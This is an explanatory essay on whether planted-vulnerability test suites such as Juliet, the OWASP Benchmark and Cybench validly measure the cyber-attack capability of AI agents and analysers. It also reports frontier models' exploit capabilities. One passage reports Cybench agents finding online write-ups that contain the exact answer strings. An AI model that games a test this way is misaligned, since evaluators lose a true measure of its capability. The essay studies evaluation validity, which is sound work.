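# Can test suites of planted vulnerabilities measure the offensive cyber capability of AI agents?

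## What are planted-vulnerability tests, and what would make one valid?

A planted vulnerability is a security flaw that someone put into a program or network on purpose, so that testers know where it is, while an organic vulnerability is one that developers introduced by accident in real software. For about twenty years, testers have used planted vulnerabilities to grade tools that search code for flaws. Two large collections used for this are Juliet, which the US National Security Agency first generated in 2011, and the OWASP Benchmark, its counterpart for web applications. Evaluators have since used planted vulnerabilities to test AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps toward a goal. They place the agent in a cyber range, a simulated system or network where it can attempt attacks, and count how many of the attacks succeed.

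Planted flaws are useful in both settings because whoever planted them knows where they are and can score the results. Whether the scores predict anything outside the test is a separate question. It has become pressing because AI companies now use such scores, along with other evidence, to decide how tightly to guard a model.

Two catalogues with confusingly similar names come up often in this subject. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, as the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) labels CVE records with CWE types in its own database.

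MITRE's *CWE-369*, the catalogue's entry for division by zero, has a harmless example: a function that computes an average response time. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
average(time, requests):
    return time / requests
```

If no requests have come in, the function divides by zero and the program may crash. The fixed twin checks first:

```
average(time, requests):
    if requests == 0:
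        report an error and stop
    return time / requests
```

Juliet contains thousands of such pairs of flawed and fixed functions. The fixed versions expose false alarms, because a tool that flagged every division would catch the flaw in the flawed version but also wrongly report one in the fixed version.

Two kinds of tool could find the flaw. A static analyser examines code without running it. According to MITRE, it typically builds a model of how data and control flow through the program, then searches for risky paths from where input enters to where the program acts on it. A fuzzer runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail.

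### Flagging, triggering and exploiting

A tool flags the flaw in the averaging function by pointing to the division and reporting that nothing prevents the count from being zero. It triggers the flaw by producing a run in which the count is zero and the program fails. Someone exploits the flaw by using that failure to achieve an attacker's goal. There is little to gain here because the only consequence MITRE lists is a crash, which would help an attacker who wanted to take a service offline but not one who wanted to read its data.

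Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. Black (2025), in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, a guide to NIST's public collection of flawed programs, notes that a few lines of code can look dangerous in isolation but be safe in context, because the program filters the input earlier or takes it only from a reliable source. It may also be hard to tell whether the program ever reaches those lines. Conversely, a fuzzer can crash a program without identifying the faulty line.

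The term "exploit" is used inconsistently. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), a NIST evaluation of static analysers, uses it as another name for a proof of vulnerability, an input which shows that a bug can be triggered. In tests of AI agents, the word means much more. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks gives the agent a triggering input, from which it must build a working exploit. The agent therefore does not have to find the bug or work out how to trigger it.

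Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions, gives the agent a sandboxed problem and scores only the end result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counted a challenge as solved if, within three attempts, the agent submitted the right "flag", a hidden string that a successful solution uncovers. An agent that found the weakness but failed at the last step scored zero, the same as an agent that found nothing.

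Analyser scores on Juliet measure flagging, but offensive capability includes all three tasks, so a Juliet score could measure only part of it at best.

### What evaluators mean by offensive capability

Definitions of a cyber-capable AI agent differ a good deal in what they require. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* uses the term for any model that, once set up as an agent, can perform tasks from offensive-security practice, such as discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, moving from one compromised machine to others, and chaining such steps together with tools. A model could meet this definition inside a simulation, and the paper warns that the benchmarks behind the definition do not estimate real-world risk.

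OpenAI sets a much harder standard in its internal safety policy, which has two levels for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model reaches the lower level, High, if it can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two routes to the upper level, Critical. One is to produce working zero-day exploits at every level of severity, without human intervention, against many critical systems that are in real use and hardened (specially protected against attack). The other is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

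Most of the terms in the first route rule out some convenient test. A zero-day is a vulnerability not yet publicly known, which excludes anything built from published CVEs. "Hardened" excludes small sample programs, and "many" means that one success is not enough. Tests that give the agent somebody else's triggering input are also excluded, because the agent has had human help. A freshly planted flaw resembles a zero-day in that no public record of it exists, so a model cannot have read about it in training. But testers chose its location, and attackers and defenders have not spent years searching around it.

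The classification determines when OpenAI must have safeguards in place. Its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires them before the company deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if the company doesn't plan a release.

In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that test items or their answers might be in the training data, it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a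 hardened operating system into working exploits.

The perfect benchmark score could not have supported the conclusion alone, because the benchmark used known vulnerabilities, which are not zero-days. The threshold also requires a model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI's summary of what Astra can do makes the weaker claim that it works "without a person guiding each step".

### Validity belongs to the inference

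Psychologists have studied test validity for much longer than computer scientists have. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a score and of the actions they base on that interpretation. On this view, nobody can certify a test as valid once and for all.

Suppose an analyser flags 90% of the division-by-zero flaws in Juliet. The score is almost direct evidence that the analyser recognises this mistake in short programs. We would need a comparison with real browsers to conclude that it would find most such mistakes in a web browser. To conclude that an attacker who owned the tool would break into more systems, we would need an account of everything between finding a flaw and profiting from it.

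Messick names two flaws that can undermine an inference from a test score, and thinks every test has both. First, the test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, the ability it is supposed to measure. Juliet has this flaw if anyone treats it as a test of offence. Second, the score may reflect something irrelevant to the construct. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a pupil knows the subject but reads the questions badly; a rigid answer format can do the same to an agent. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, because the test contains stray clues or the material is already familiar. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a case from Cybench in which agents found online write-ups containing the exact answer strings.

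What counts as irrelevant depends on how the score will be used. Reading skill distorts a test of subject knowledge, but Messick notes that it belongs in the score if the aim is only to predict performance in work that also requires reading. Web search raises the same issue for agents, since real attackers search too. Looking up how a known flaw works is part of an attacker's job, but copying the answer string would not help an agent against a real target.

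Criterion evidence, which is agreement between test scores and performance on the real task, gives the most direct support for an inference from those scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) singles out predictive evidence, which shows whether a score forecasts performance in deployment. For a static analyser, the organic vulnerabilities it finds in production software can serve as the criterion. The criterion for an attacking agent is success against real, defended systems, but evaluators cannot lawfully let an agent attack other people's networks without permission. Messick argues that validity does not depend on any single form of evidence, but that when a criterion study is impossible, the other forms have to provide more of the support.

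Agreement between tests is easier to obtain. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant evidence. But two planted suites can agree because they share a defect. If both reward the recognition of short, stereotyped programs, their scores will correlate without measuring how well an agent can attack a browser.

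Makers of language-model tests often provide no evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 with a team of 29 experts. Only 53% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. About 35% compared the benchmark with others of its kind and 31% with a more realistic setting, while fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Agreement between reviewers was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the shortage of realistic comparisons is too large to be explained by reviewer disagreement.

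### NIST's three properties of an ideal test

NIST faced this problem earlier with static analysers. It has organised six Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE), in which toolmakers run their products on a common set of programs and NIST analyses the output. The report on the fifth, SATE V, set out three properties of an ideal test suite, which are restated by Black and by Delaitre et al. The code should be representative of real software, the testers should know every flaw in it and where each one is (the ground truth), and there should be enough comparable flaws to support statistics.

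Ground truth matters because of the way testers compute recall, the share of the flaws present that a tool finds:

recall = flaws found / (flaws found + flaws missed)

Without an answer key, nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a search missed. NIST's first exposition had this problem because it used ordinary open-source programs. Research on fuzzers has the same problem. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* that the scarcity of ground truth is partly why there is no consensus on which fuzzing techniques work best. Exploitation is a little different, because a working exploit is itself proof of success. The two unreported flaws Astra found in V8 counted as successes without an answer key, but nobody can say what share of V8's remaining flaws the model missed.

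A test suite needs many flaws of each type to measure a tool's recall precisely. If a tool finds 6 of 12 flaws of some type, its measured recall is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 75%, too wide to separate a poor tool from a good one. If it finds 500 of 1,000, the interval shrinks to roughly 47% to 53%. This assumes that the thousand flaws differ from one another. A thousand variations on one template may provide much less information than a thousand distinct flaws.

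According to NIST, each readily available source of test programs has two of the properties and lacks the third:

| Source of flaws | Representative code | Ground truth | Enough flaws for statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production software | Yes | No | Yes, if the program is large |
| Production software with CVE records | Yes | Yes, for the recorded flaws | No |
| Synthetic suites such as Juliet | No | Yes | Yes |

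The middle row is generous, because CVE records cover only the flaws that have been found, and the same program may contain others. The number of known vulnerabilities is also small. When NIST's team searched the bug tracker of Wireshark 1.2.0, a widely used network analyser, it found 49, which it then had to divide among several types.

Program size is only one way in which synthetic suites are unrepresentative of real software. Generated programs also lack its development history. Delaitre and colleagues add that synthetic suites pair every flawed case with a sound one, whereas flawed places are far rarer in production code. On a balanced suite, a hypothetical tool that flags 90% of flawed places and 10% of sound ones would be correct in nine out of ten warnings. In a program where one place in a thousand is flawed, fewer than one in a hundred of the same tool's warnings would be correct.

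NIST has tried to get all three properties at once by planting flaws in production programs. The tools found the planted flaws at a different rate from the organic ones, and Delaitre and colleagues concluded that the planted flaws needed to be better.

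## How do Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark plant flaws and compute scores?

The NSA's Center for Assured Software (CAS) built Juliet to study static analysers. CAS had earlier run analysers on what it called natural software, such as open-source programs. NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for Java* (2012), the user guide to the Java half of the suite, lists the drawbacks of this approach. Reviewers had to check every warning and often couldn't reach a confident verdict in a reasonable time. Tools were hard to compare, because one might report where dangerous data entered the program and another where the program misused it. People also had to search the code by hand to find flaws that every tool had missed. CAS considered planting flaws in natural software, but it expected such studies to be too complex and to cover fewer kinds of mistake, so it wrote small programs instead.

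NIST distributes Juliet through its public collection of flawed programs, the Software Assurance Reference Dataset. According to Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, it is the largest synthetic suite there, and version 1.0 already had about 60,000 cases covering 177 CWE types. Black (2018), in *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*, dates that version to December 2010 (other accounts give 2011) and describes the later ones:

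| Version | Released | C and C++ cases | Java cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2010 | 45,324 | 13,801 | 59,125 |
| 1.1 | 2011 | 57,099 | 23,957 | 81,056 |
| 1.2 | May 2013 | 61,387 | 25,477 | 86,864 |
| 1.3 | October 2017 | 64,099 | 28,886 | 92,985 |

The last increase came from about 6,100 new cases in which a program adds one to a number already at its maximum or subtracts one from a number at its minimum. NIST noticed these were missing while tracking down a bug in another project.

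### How one flaw becomes many Juliet cases

CAS generated most of the cases with a program called the Test Case Template Engine. A developer gives the engine a source file containing the flaw. For flaws that involve data, the code has two parts: a source, where a value comes from, and a sink, where the program uses it. Either part can be safe or unsafe. For division by zero, a simplified case looks like this:

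```
bad:       data = number read from a file
           result = 100 / data

goodG2B:   data = 2
           result = 100 / data

goodB2G:   data = number read from a file
           if data is not 0:
               result = 100 / data
```

In "goodG2B", a good source feeds a bad sink, and in "goodB2G", a bad source feeds a good sink. A tool that flags every division will wrongly flag goodG2B, and one that flags every use of a number from a file will wrongly flag goodB2G. To get both of these and the flawed version right, a tool has to connect the source with the sink.

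The engine then puts the same code into a series of "flow variants". Variant 01 is the plain form. The control-flow variants wrap the code in a branch or loop whose outcome is usually obvious to a human reader, such as `if (5 == 5)` or `while(true)`, or in a test of a function that always returns true. The data-flow variants lengthen the route from source to sink. In one, the number passes through methods in five classes, and in others it is passed inside a linked list or a hash map. A tool that recognises the plain flaw may miss it on these longer routes, and CAS wanted to find out where that happens.

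The guide lists 37 flow variants and 1,850 division-by-zero cases for Java. Fifty starting forms would produce that many cases if the engine ran each through all 37 variants. Some flaws allow fewer variants, and CAS hand-wrote the cases that the engine could not handle, in their simplest form only. Across the Java half of version 1.2, 841 flaw types became 25,477 cases, or about 30 each.

Repeating each flaw in many variants helps test how well a tool follows control and data flow. But variants of one flaw are not independent tests, so the sample size for measuring how many kinds of mistake a tool recognises is closer to 841 than to 25,477.

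The cases are also spread unevenly across weakness types. Array-index errors, integer overflow, integer underflow, SQL injection, division by zero and uncontrolled memory allocation make up about half of the Java cases, while dead code has a single case, so a recall figure pooled over all the cases mostly reflects performance on a few types.

Some important flaws cannot be planted this way. The Java cases cover 11 of the 25 entries on a 2011 list of the most dangerous software errors. Ten of the 14 missing entries are design problems that, according to NSA, do not fit the suite's structure. They include missing authentication and missing authorization, which cannot be shown in a function that just reads a number and divides by it, because such a function has no users.

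### Errors in Juliet's answer key

Juliet can provide ground truth only if its code is correctly labeled as flawed or fixed. While preparing version 1.2, CAS removed the cases for eight CWE types in Java and seven in C and C++ because it judged them invalid. Users kept finding problems, and the corrections in version 1.3 changed 21,552 files. Black gives the number of systematic problems as about two dozen in the release note's introduction but about fourteen in its abstract.

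Some of the code labelled as flawed contained no flaw. In 96 C cases, code that should have written past the end of a block of memory copied only as many bytes as the block could hold. The command-injection cases, which filled 8,120 files, compiled and ran on Unix but did not allow an injection there. An analyser that correctly reported no flaw in such code would have scored lower on recall.

The opposite error affected 576 integer-overflow cases, where the fixed code had a faulty guard. In many of them, the guard could let through the most negative integer, which would then overflow. Under the answer key, a correct warning about this overflow would have counted as a false alarm.

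A third problem especially affected strict tools. Thousands of C cases allocated memory and used it without checking that the allocation had succeeded. If an allocation fails, the C standard doesn't define what the program will do when it uses that memory. The analyser Frama-C stopped at that point, before it reached the planted flaw. SATE V therefore combined the results of two Frama-C runs, one assuming that every allocation succeeded and the other that every allocation failed. Version 1.3 added the missing check to 11,619 files.

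Hundreds of files still have faulty range checks, and thousands of cases contain dead code that the metadata does not record. Many flawed cases take no user input or never visibly fail, while others crash on almost any input. This matters little for static analysers, which only read the code, but it makes those cases poor tests of whether a tool can find the particular input that triggers a flaw. Black suggests that cases in future versions should run normally on some inputs and fail on others, and ideally contain exploitable vulnerabilities.

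Black considers the most widespread problem to be the way thousands of cases "fix" a flaw. The goodG2B code above, for example, avoids division by zero by setting the number to 2, so the program no longer reads a number from a file. A real patch would keep the input and add a check, as goodB2G does. A tool can tell the flawed version from the hard-coded fix by checking only whether the data comes from outside the program, so success on such a pair is weak evidence that it would recognise a real repair.

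NIST had no plan for a version 1.4 when Black wrote. CAS intended to generate a custom suite for each user, partly because toolmakers are tempted to tune their products to a fixed suite. NIST now marks *Juliet C/C++ 1.2*, *Juliet Java 1.2* and *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support*, one packaging of the newer C and C++ cases, as deprecated. It keeps them available so researchers can repeat earlier work, but advises against using them for new work.

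### The OWASP Benchmark

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, published the first version of its Benchmark in April 2015, with 20,983 test cases in Java. It wanted to measure the speed, coverage and accuracy of tools that detect vulnerabilities, so that buyers and users would know what to expect.

Each case is a servlet, a small program that answers requests to a web server. One early example reads a cookie from the visitor's browser and puts its unchecked value into a query to a directory of users. Other cases look much the same but are harmless, for instance because the program replaces the visitor's data with a fixed value before using it. A spreadsheet lists the CWE type of every case and whether the vulnerability is real.

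The first version of the OWASP Benchmark was suitable only for static analysers, because it did not run as an application. Version 1.2, released in June 2016, is a working web application with a page for every case. It has 2,740 cases over 11 CWE types, of which 1,415 are exploitable and 1,325 are harmless look-alikes. OWASP included far fewer cases than in the first version because scanners that probe a website from outside would otherwise take too long or run out of memory. Even so, the maintainers could not get Burp or ZAP, two popular scanners, to scan the whole application in one run.

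Because the OWASP Benchmark can be run, the same cases can test static analysers, outside scanners and tools that monitor a program from within as it runs. Its developers could also check their labels, and they reworked the flawed cases so that each could be exploited. Many of Juliet's flawed cases, by contrast, produce no visible failure.

However, a tool does not have to exploit anything to score. A static analyser gets credit for reporting the expected type of flaw in the right file, and a scanner for reporting it at the right web address. The application is still a collection of separate exercises. OWASP warned that most real applications are considerably harder to analyse, and that some coding patterns in the tests may be rare in practice.

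Toolmakers have disputed some of the OWASP Benchmark's labels. Early versions labeled one group of cross-site scripting cases harmless because the malicious data would have to arrive in a cookie, and OWASP reasoned that an attacker would already need a similar flaw to set the cookie. Several vendors disagreed, and in August 2015 OWASP removed the cases without deciding who was right.

In *Takeaways from building a SAST product*, SonarSource, the company behind the SonarQube analyser, objects to most of the path-traversal cases, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the permitted folder. These cases treat creating an object that refers to a file as the flaw, but SonarSource sees a risk only if the program then reads or writes the file. It discarded 372 of the 1,572 injection cases, partly for this reason, and reported a score of 84 on the rest. SonarSource had an obvious interest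 in the outcome, and its score is not comparable with scores on the full suite. Its objection is still reasonable, and it shows that an answer key can depend on judgement even when the testers wrote all the code.

A tool's settings can also change its score. By default, Checkmarx's analyser reports flaws in code that can never run, because the company thinks developers should fix them. The Benchmark counts these reports as false alarms, so the project's website explains how to turn them off before the test. The resulting score is for a non-default configuration.

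### From warnings to scores

Both suites use the same basic counts. On Juliet, a warning of the right type counts as a true positive if it points to a method or class with "bad" in its name, and as a false positive if the name contains "good". (These names also give the answers away to any language model that reads them.) Testers usually ignore warnings of other types, because the cases contain unplanned flaws that nobody has catalogued. Besides recall, the main measures are:

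```
false-positive rate = harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases
precision           = correct warnings / all warnings
Youden index        = recall - false-positive rate
```

The Youden index, which comes from medical testing, is recall (also called the true-positive rate) minus the false-positive rate. OWASP multiplies it by 100 to get its score. A tool that flags everything has a recall and a false-positive rate of 100%, so it scores 0. A tool that reports nothing also scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0 on average. OWASP calculates the score for each category of flaw and then averages the categories. One case in a category of 50 therefore affects the overall result ten times as much as one case in a category of 500.

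Other ways of summarizing the same test can make a scanner look better. ZAP publishes the share of cases its scanner gets right, which was 224 out of 251, or 89%, for command injection. A scanner that reported nothing would score roughly 50% on that measure, because roughly half of the cases are harmless.

Precision has a similar weakness on balanced suites. In slides about its tool studies, CAS gave the example of a tool that works like grep, a plain text-search program, and flags everything that looks suspicious. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. The F-score, a kind of average of the two, is a respectable 0.67, even though the tool cannot tell flawed code from fixed code.

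CAS and NIST therefore also use discrimination, which credits a tool for a Juliet case only if it flags the flawed code and raises no false alarm on the fixed code. The text search gets zero. CAS defines the discrimination rate as the share of test cases on which a tool gets this credit. If every flawed function has exactly one fixed version, the rate can't be lower than the Youden index. For example, a tool with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% must succeed on at least 60% of the pairs, because it finds the flaw in 80% of them and false alarms can disqualify at most 20%. The discrimination rate can't be calculated for the OWASP Benchmark, because each of its cases is either flawed or harmless and has no designated counterpart.

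In the SATE V results on Juliet, Cohen and colleagues report that one analyser, Tool F, had a discrimination of 93% but a recall of only 56% on the weakness types it looks for. A tool cannot discriminate on more cases than it detects, so the 93% probably refers only to the flaws that Tool F found. Tool F reported only 9% of the weakness types in the suite, while Tool B reported 42% but had a recall of 25% on them. A buyer might therefore prefer Tool B for its breadth but would prefer Tool F for depth on a few types.

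### Why half-flawed suites mislead about false alarms

Suppose a tool has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in every category of the OWASP Benchmark. It scores 60. Now suppose it keeps the same two rates on a program with 10,000 places where a flaw of the relevant kind could occur, of which one in 100 is flawed:

| | OWASP Benchmark | Program with 1% of sites flawed |
|---|---|---|
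| Flawed sites | 1,415 | 100 |
| Sound sites | 1,325 | 9,900 |
| Flaws found | 1,132 | 80 |
| False alarms | 265 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 81% | 4% |
| Youden index × 100 | 60 | 60 |

In the program with few flaws, a developer would have to read about 25 false alarms for every real flaw. This is because the program has 99 sound sites for each flawed one, not because the tool is worse at judging any single site. To keep its precision at 81%, the tool would have to cut its false-positive rate from 20% to about 0.2%.

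The OWASP score stays at 60 because it uses only the two rates, which do not depend on how common flaws are. That makes it a fairer measure of discrimination than precision is on a balanced suite, but tools with the same score can still differ in ways that users would notice. A tool with 60% recall and no false alarms scores 60, as does a tool with 100% recall and a 40% false-positive rate. In the program above, every warning from the first tool would be correct, while the second would find all 100 flaws but also raise 3,960 false alarms. A developer with an hour to review warnings would want the first tool, whereas a team preparing a critical system for release might accept the second.

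The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is the same in real code as in the suite, which may not be true. OWASP designed its harmless cases to look dangerous. Much of the sound code in an ordinary program doesn't look dangerous, so a tool might flag far less than 20% of it. But real code is also more complicated, which could lead to more mistakes on code that does look suspicious. The 4% therefore illustrates how much the balance of flawed and harmless cases matters, and isn't a forecast for any particular tool.

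When CAS released Juliet, it warned users that results on the suite may not predict results on natural code. Juliet includes each flawed and each sound construct regardless of how common it is in practice, and the NSA guide says that false-positive rates may be very different on natural code. On recall, the guide warns that two tools with similar results on Juliet could perform very differently on natural code if one finds common flaws and the other only rare ones. A tool that does badly on Juliet may also still do well on natural code.

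## Did high scores predict what tools found in real software?

Most evaluations of static analysers have used only planted flaws, so they don't show whether tools that score well also do well on real software. In *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran seven Java analysers on both the planted flaws in the OWASP Benchmark and 165 vulnerabilities in real software with CVE records.

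The team began with 161 tools that support Java and excluded 154. Of those excluded, 54 were commercial and 41 had no public documentation of their detection rules. Most of the others were no longer maintained or did not suit large automated runs. The team also required each tool to detect at least two types of flaw on a synthetic suite such as the OWASP Benchmark, so the comparison left out any tool that failed badly on planted flaws.

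For the organic flaws, they searched public advisories for open-source Java programs with a published vulnerability and a known fix. They found 680 and managed to build 165, each in a flawed version and a patched one. Three security experts checked which methods contained the flaw. Assembling the collection took 13.5 person-months and the checking took another three, which helps explain why so many researchers have settled for Juliet.

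Under the strictest counting rule, a tool found a CVE only if it flagged a method that contained the flaw and reported the right type of weakness, which the team confirmed by hand. Under the loosest rule, any warning in an affected file counted.

| Tool | F-score on the OWASP Benchmark | CVEs found, strict rule | CVEs found, loose rule | Strict finds still reported after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
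| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | 17 | 34 | 16 |
| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 | 60 | 4 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 | 24 | 5 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 | 57 | 6 |
| SonarQube (free edition) | 27.0% | 9 | 22 | 5 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 | 29 | 4 |

Contrast had the highest score on the planted flaws but found one of the 165 real ones. Horusec, which mostly searches for text patterns and does not trace data through the program, came fifth on the planted flaws and first on the real ones. It still found just 21 of the real flaws, or 12.7%. All seven tools together found 48, or 29%.

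Li and colleagues conclude that the tools generally do badly on real flaws, which is right, and well on planted ones, which is true of only three of the seven. A tool that flagged every case in the OWASP Benchmark, like the text search in CAS's example, would have an F-score of about 68%, and the other four tools scored below that.

### Do the two rankings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. Li and colleagues did not report one, but their figures are enough to work it out:

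| | Rank on the OWASP Benchmark | Rank on CVEs (strict rule) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| CodeQL | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Horusec | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| SonarQube | 6 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Insider | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 58.5, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 58.5) / (7 × 48), or about −0.04. Correcting for the tie between Semgrep and SonarQube makes it −0.05, and under the loose counting rule it is −0.07. On these figures, a tool's rank on the OWASP Benchmark did not predict its rank on real flaws.

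Seven tools are too few to support a firm conclusion. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the figures are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Contrast alone accounts for 36 of the 58.5 in squared rank differences. Without it the correlation is 0.52, and without Horusec as well it is 0.82. Dropping awkward tools after seeing the results would not be a valid way to correct the estimate, but these large changes show that it is unstable.

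Another reason for caution is that the entry requirement removed tools that detected almost nothing on planted flaws. These tools might well have done badly on real flaws too, and leaving out such tools tends to weaken a correlation. The two columns also measure different things, because the F-score penalises false alarms and the count of CVEs does not.

The patched versions partly make up for the second problem. If a tool gives the same warning after developers have fixed the flaw, it probably responded to risky-looking code rather than to the flaw itself. SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs repeated 16 of its 17 correct warnings on the patched code. Without such repeats, Horusec has 15 finds, CodeQL 6, Semgrep 5, SonarQube 4, SpotBugs 1, and Contrast and Insider none. The correlation for all seven tools becomes −0.14, and without Contrast it is only 0.2. Much of the apparent correlation among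 the other six tools therefore came from SpotBugs warnings that appeared whether or not the flaw was there.

An earlier comparison shows how much the conclusion can depend on the way testers summarise results on planted vulnerabilities. In 2015 Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, in *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, tested three unnamed commercial analysers on Juliet. They used 28,781 test cases, covering only weakness types that all three tools were designed to detect, 22 for C and C++ and 19 for Java. They then ran the tools on old versions of three open-source programs with 44 known vulnerabilities between them, 32 of which were in Tomcat, a Java web server.

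| Java results | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on Juliet, all cases pooled | 14% | 26% | 3% |
| Recall on Juliet, averaged over weakness types | 49% | 35% | 36% |
| Known flaws found in Tomcat, out of 32 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Tool B ranked first on the pooled figures but did worst on Tomcat. The averaged figures ranked the tools in the same order as Tomcat did. The two sets of figures differ because three of the 19 weakness types supply 88% of the Java cases, so the pooled figure mostly reflects those three. This is only weak evidence that averaging is the better predictor, because three tools fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the gap between 7 and 3 flaws out of 32 could easily be luck.

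The ranking of two C analysers also reversed between planted and real flaws, but not in every study. Flawfinder is a simple pattern-matcher, while Cppcheck also does some analysis of how data flows. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) found that Flawfinder beat Cppcheck on published vulnerabilities. An earlier study by other researchers had found the opposite on Juliet. But the 2022 paper also cites a third study, on real vulnerabilities, in which Cppcheck found 83.5% and Flawfinder 36.2%. That study counted a flaw as found if the tool flagged the right file. So the order of these two tools on real code may depend on the counting rule, and the disagreement with Juliet can't be attributed to planted flaws alone.

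### How much lower is recall on real flaws?

Lipp and colleagues ran six analysers, one of them commercial, on 27 open-source programs with 192 published vulnerabilities and about 1.15 million lines of code. Scoring real flaws is harder than scoring Juliet, where the name of the function gives the answer. An analyser usually marks the place where a flaw does its damage, while a CVE record may describe the place where the programmer went wrong. For 111 of the flaws the team knew both places, and they were in the same function in all but five cases. It therefore scored by function, and used four rules of varying strictness:

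| What counted as finding a flaw | Best single tool | Best combination of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning in at least one affected function | 53% | 70% |
| Warning of the right class in at least one affected function | 30% | 43% |
| Any warning in every affected function | 36% | 57% |
| Warning of the right class in every affected function | 20% | 31% |

The commercial tool did best under all four rules. For comparison, Lipp and colleagues cite evaluations on synthetic suites in which some analysers detected around 80% of the flaws. Infer, one of the six tools they tested, had found 79% of the flaws across four weakness categories in Juliet.

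The researchers did not run the synthetic tests themselves, so the drop from about 80% to between 20% and 53% is only a rough measurement. The figures come from different versions of the tools and different mixtures of flaws, and the choice of counting rule alone moves the best tool's result by 33 percentage points. But the best tool misses nearly half of the flaws even under the most generous rule, which counts any warning in the right function, including one about a different problem.

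Under the most generous rule, the best combination of tools found 34 more flaws than the commercial tool alone, but it also flagged an additional 15% or so of the 55,203 functions. That leaves roughly 240 extra functions to inspect for each extra flaw. Some of those extra finds would be luck, since flagging thousands more functions will catch a few flawed ones by chance.

Some tools score low even on planted flaws, as Tool B's recall in SATE V showed. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi measured pooled recall of 25%, 32% and 59% for their three tools on Juliet's C and C++ cases. On the 44 real flaws, the same tools found 8, 3 and 6, or 18%, 7% and 14%. They call the two sets of results consistent, which is true in the sense that all the tools missed many flaws in both. The agreement is weak for Tool C, which found 59% of the planted C and C++ flaws but only one of the 12 known flaws in the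 two C programs, Gzip and Dovecot. Tool A produced 8,263 warnings on Dovecot, a mail server, but found none of its eight known flaws.

A tool with recall below 50% can still do better than random guessing, although Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi describe such recall as no better. Flipping a coin for each function would also flag half of the sound ones, whereas Tool C flagged only 7% of the sound C and C++ functions. Tool A did look worse than guessing, with 25% recall and a 35% false-positive rate. The scoring partly explains this, because a warning in a flawed function counted only if it named a matching weakness type, while any warning in a sound function counted as a false alarm.

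### Why did the tools miss so many real flaws?

One reason is that the OWASP Benchmark covers only 11 CWE types, while the 165 Java CVEs cover 37. The largest group of CVEs, 57 of them, involves unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. The OWASP Benchmark has no such cases, so it could not measure how well the tools would do on a third of the real flaws. According to Li and colleagues, the tools missed 52 of the 57.

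The seven tools together found 43 (40%) of the 108 CVEs of other types. This is better than 29% but still less than half, so the missing weakness type explains only part of the gap.

A buyer could not have foreseen these misses from the tools' documentation. Contrast had rules for the broad classes that contain 113 of the CVEs, but it found only one. Its makers promised less than the figure of 113 suggests, because Li and colleagues counted a whole class as supported if the tool had a rule for any weakness within it. They also examined the 117 CVEs that every tool missed. Only three had no relevant rule in any tool, and 24 were kinds that static analysis handles badly, such as flaws that let an attacker exhaust a program's resources. For the other 90, rules existed but were too crude to recognise the flaw.

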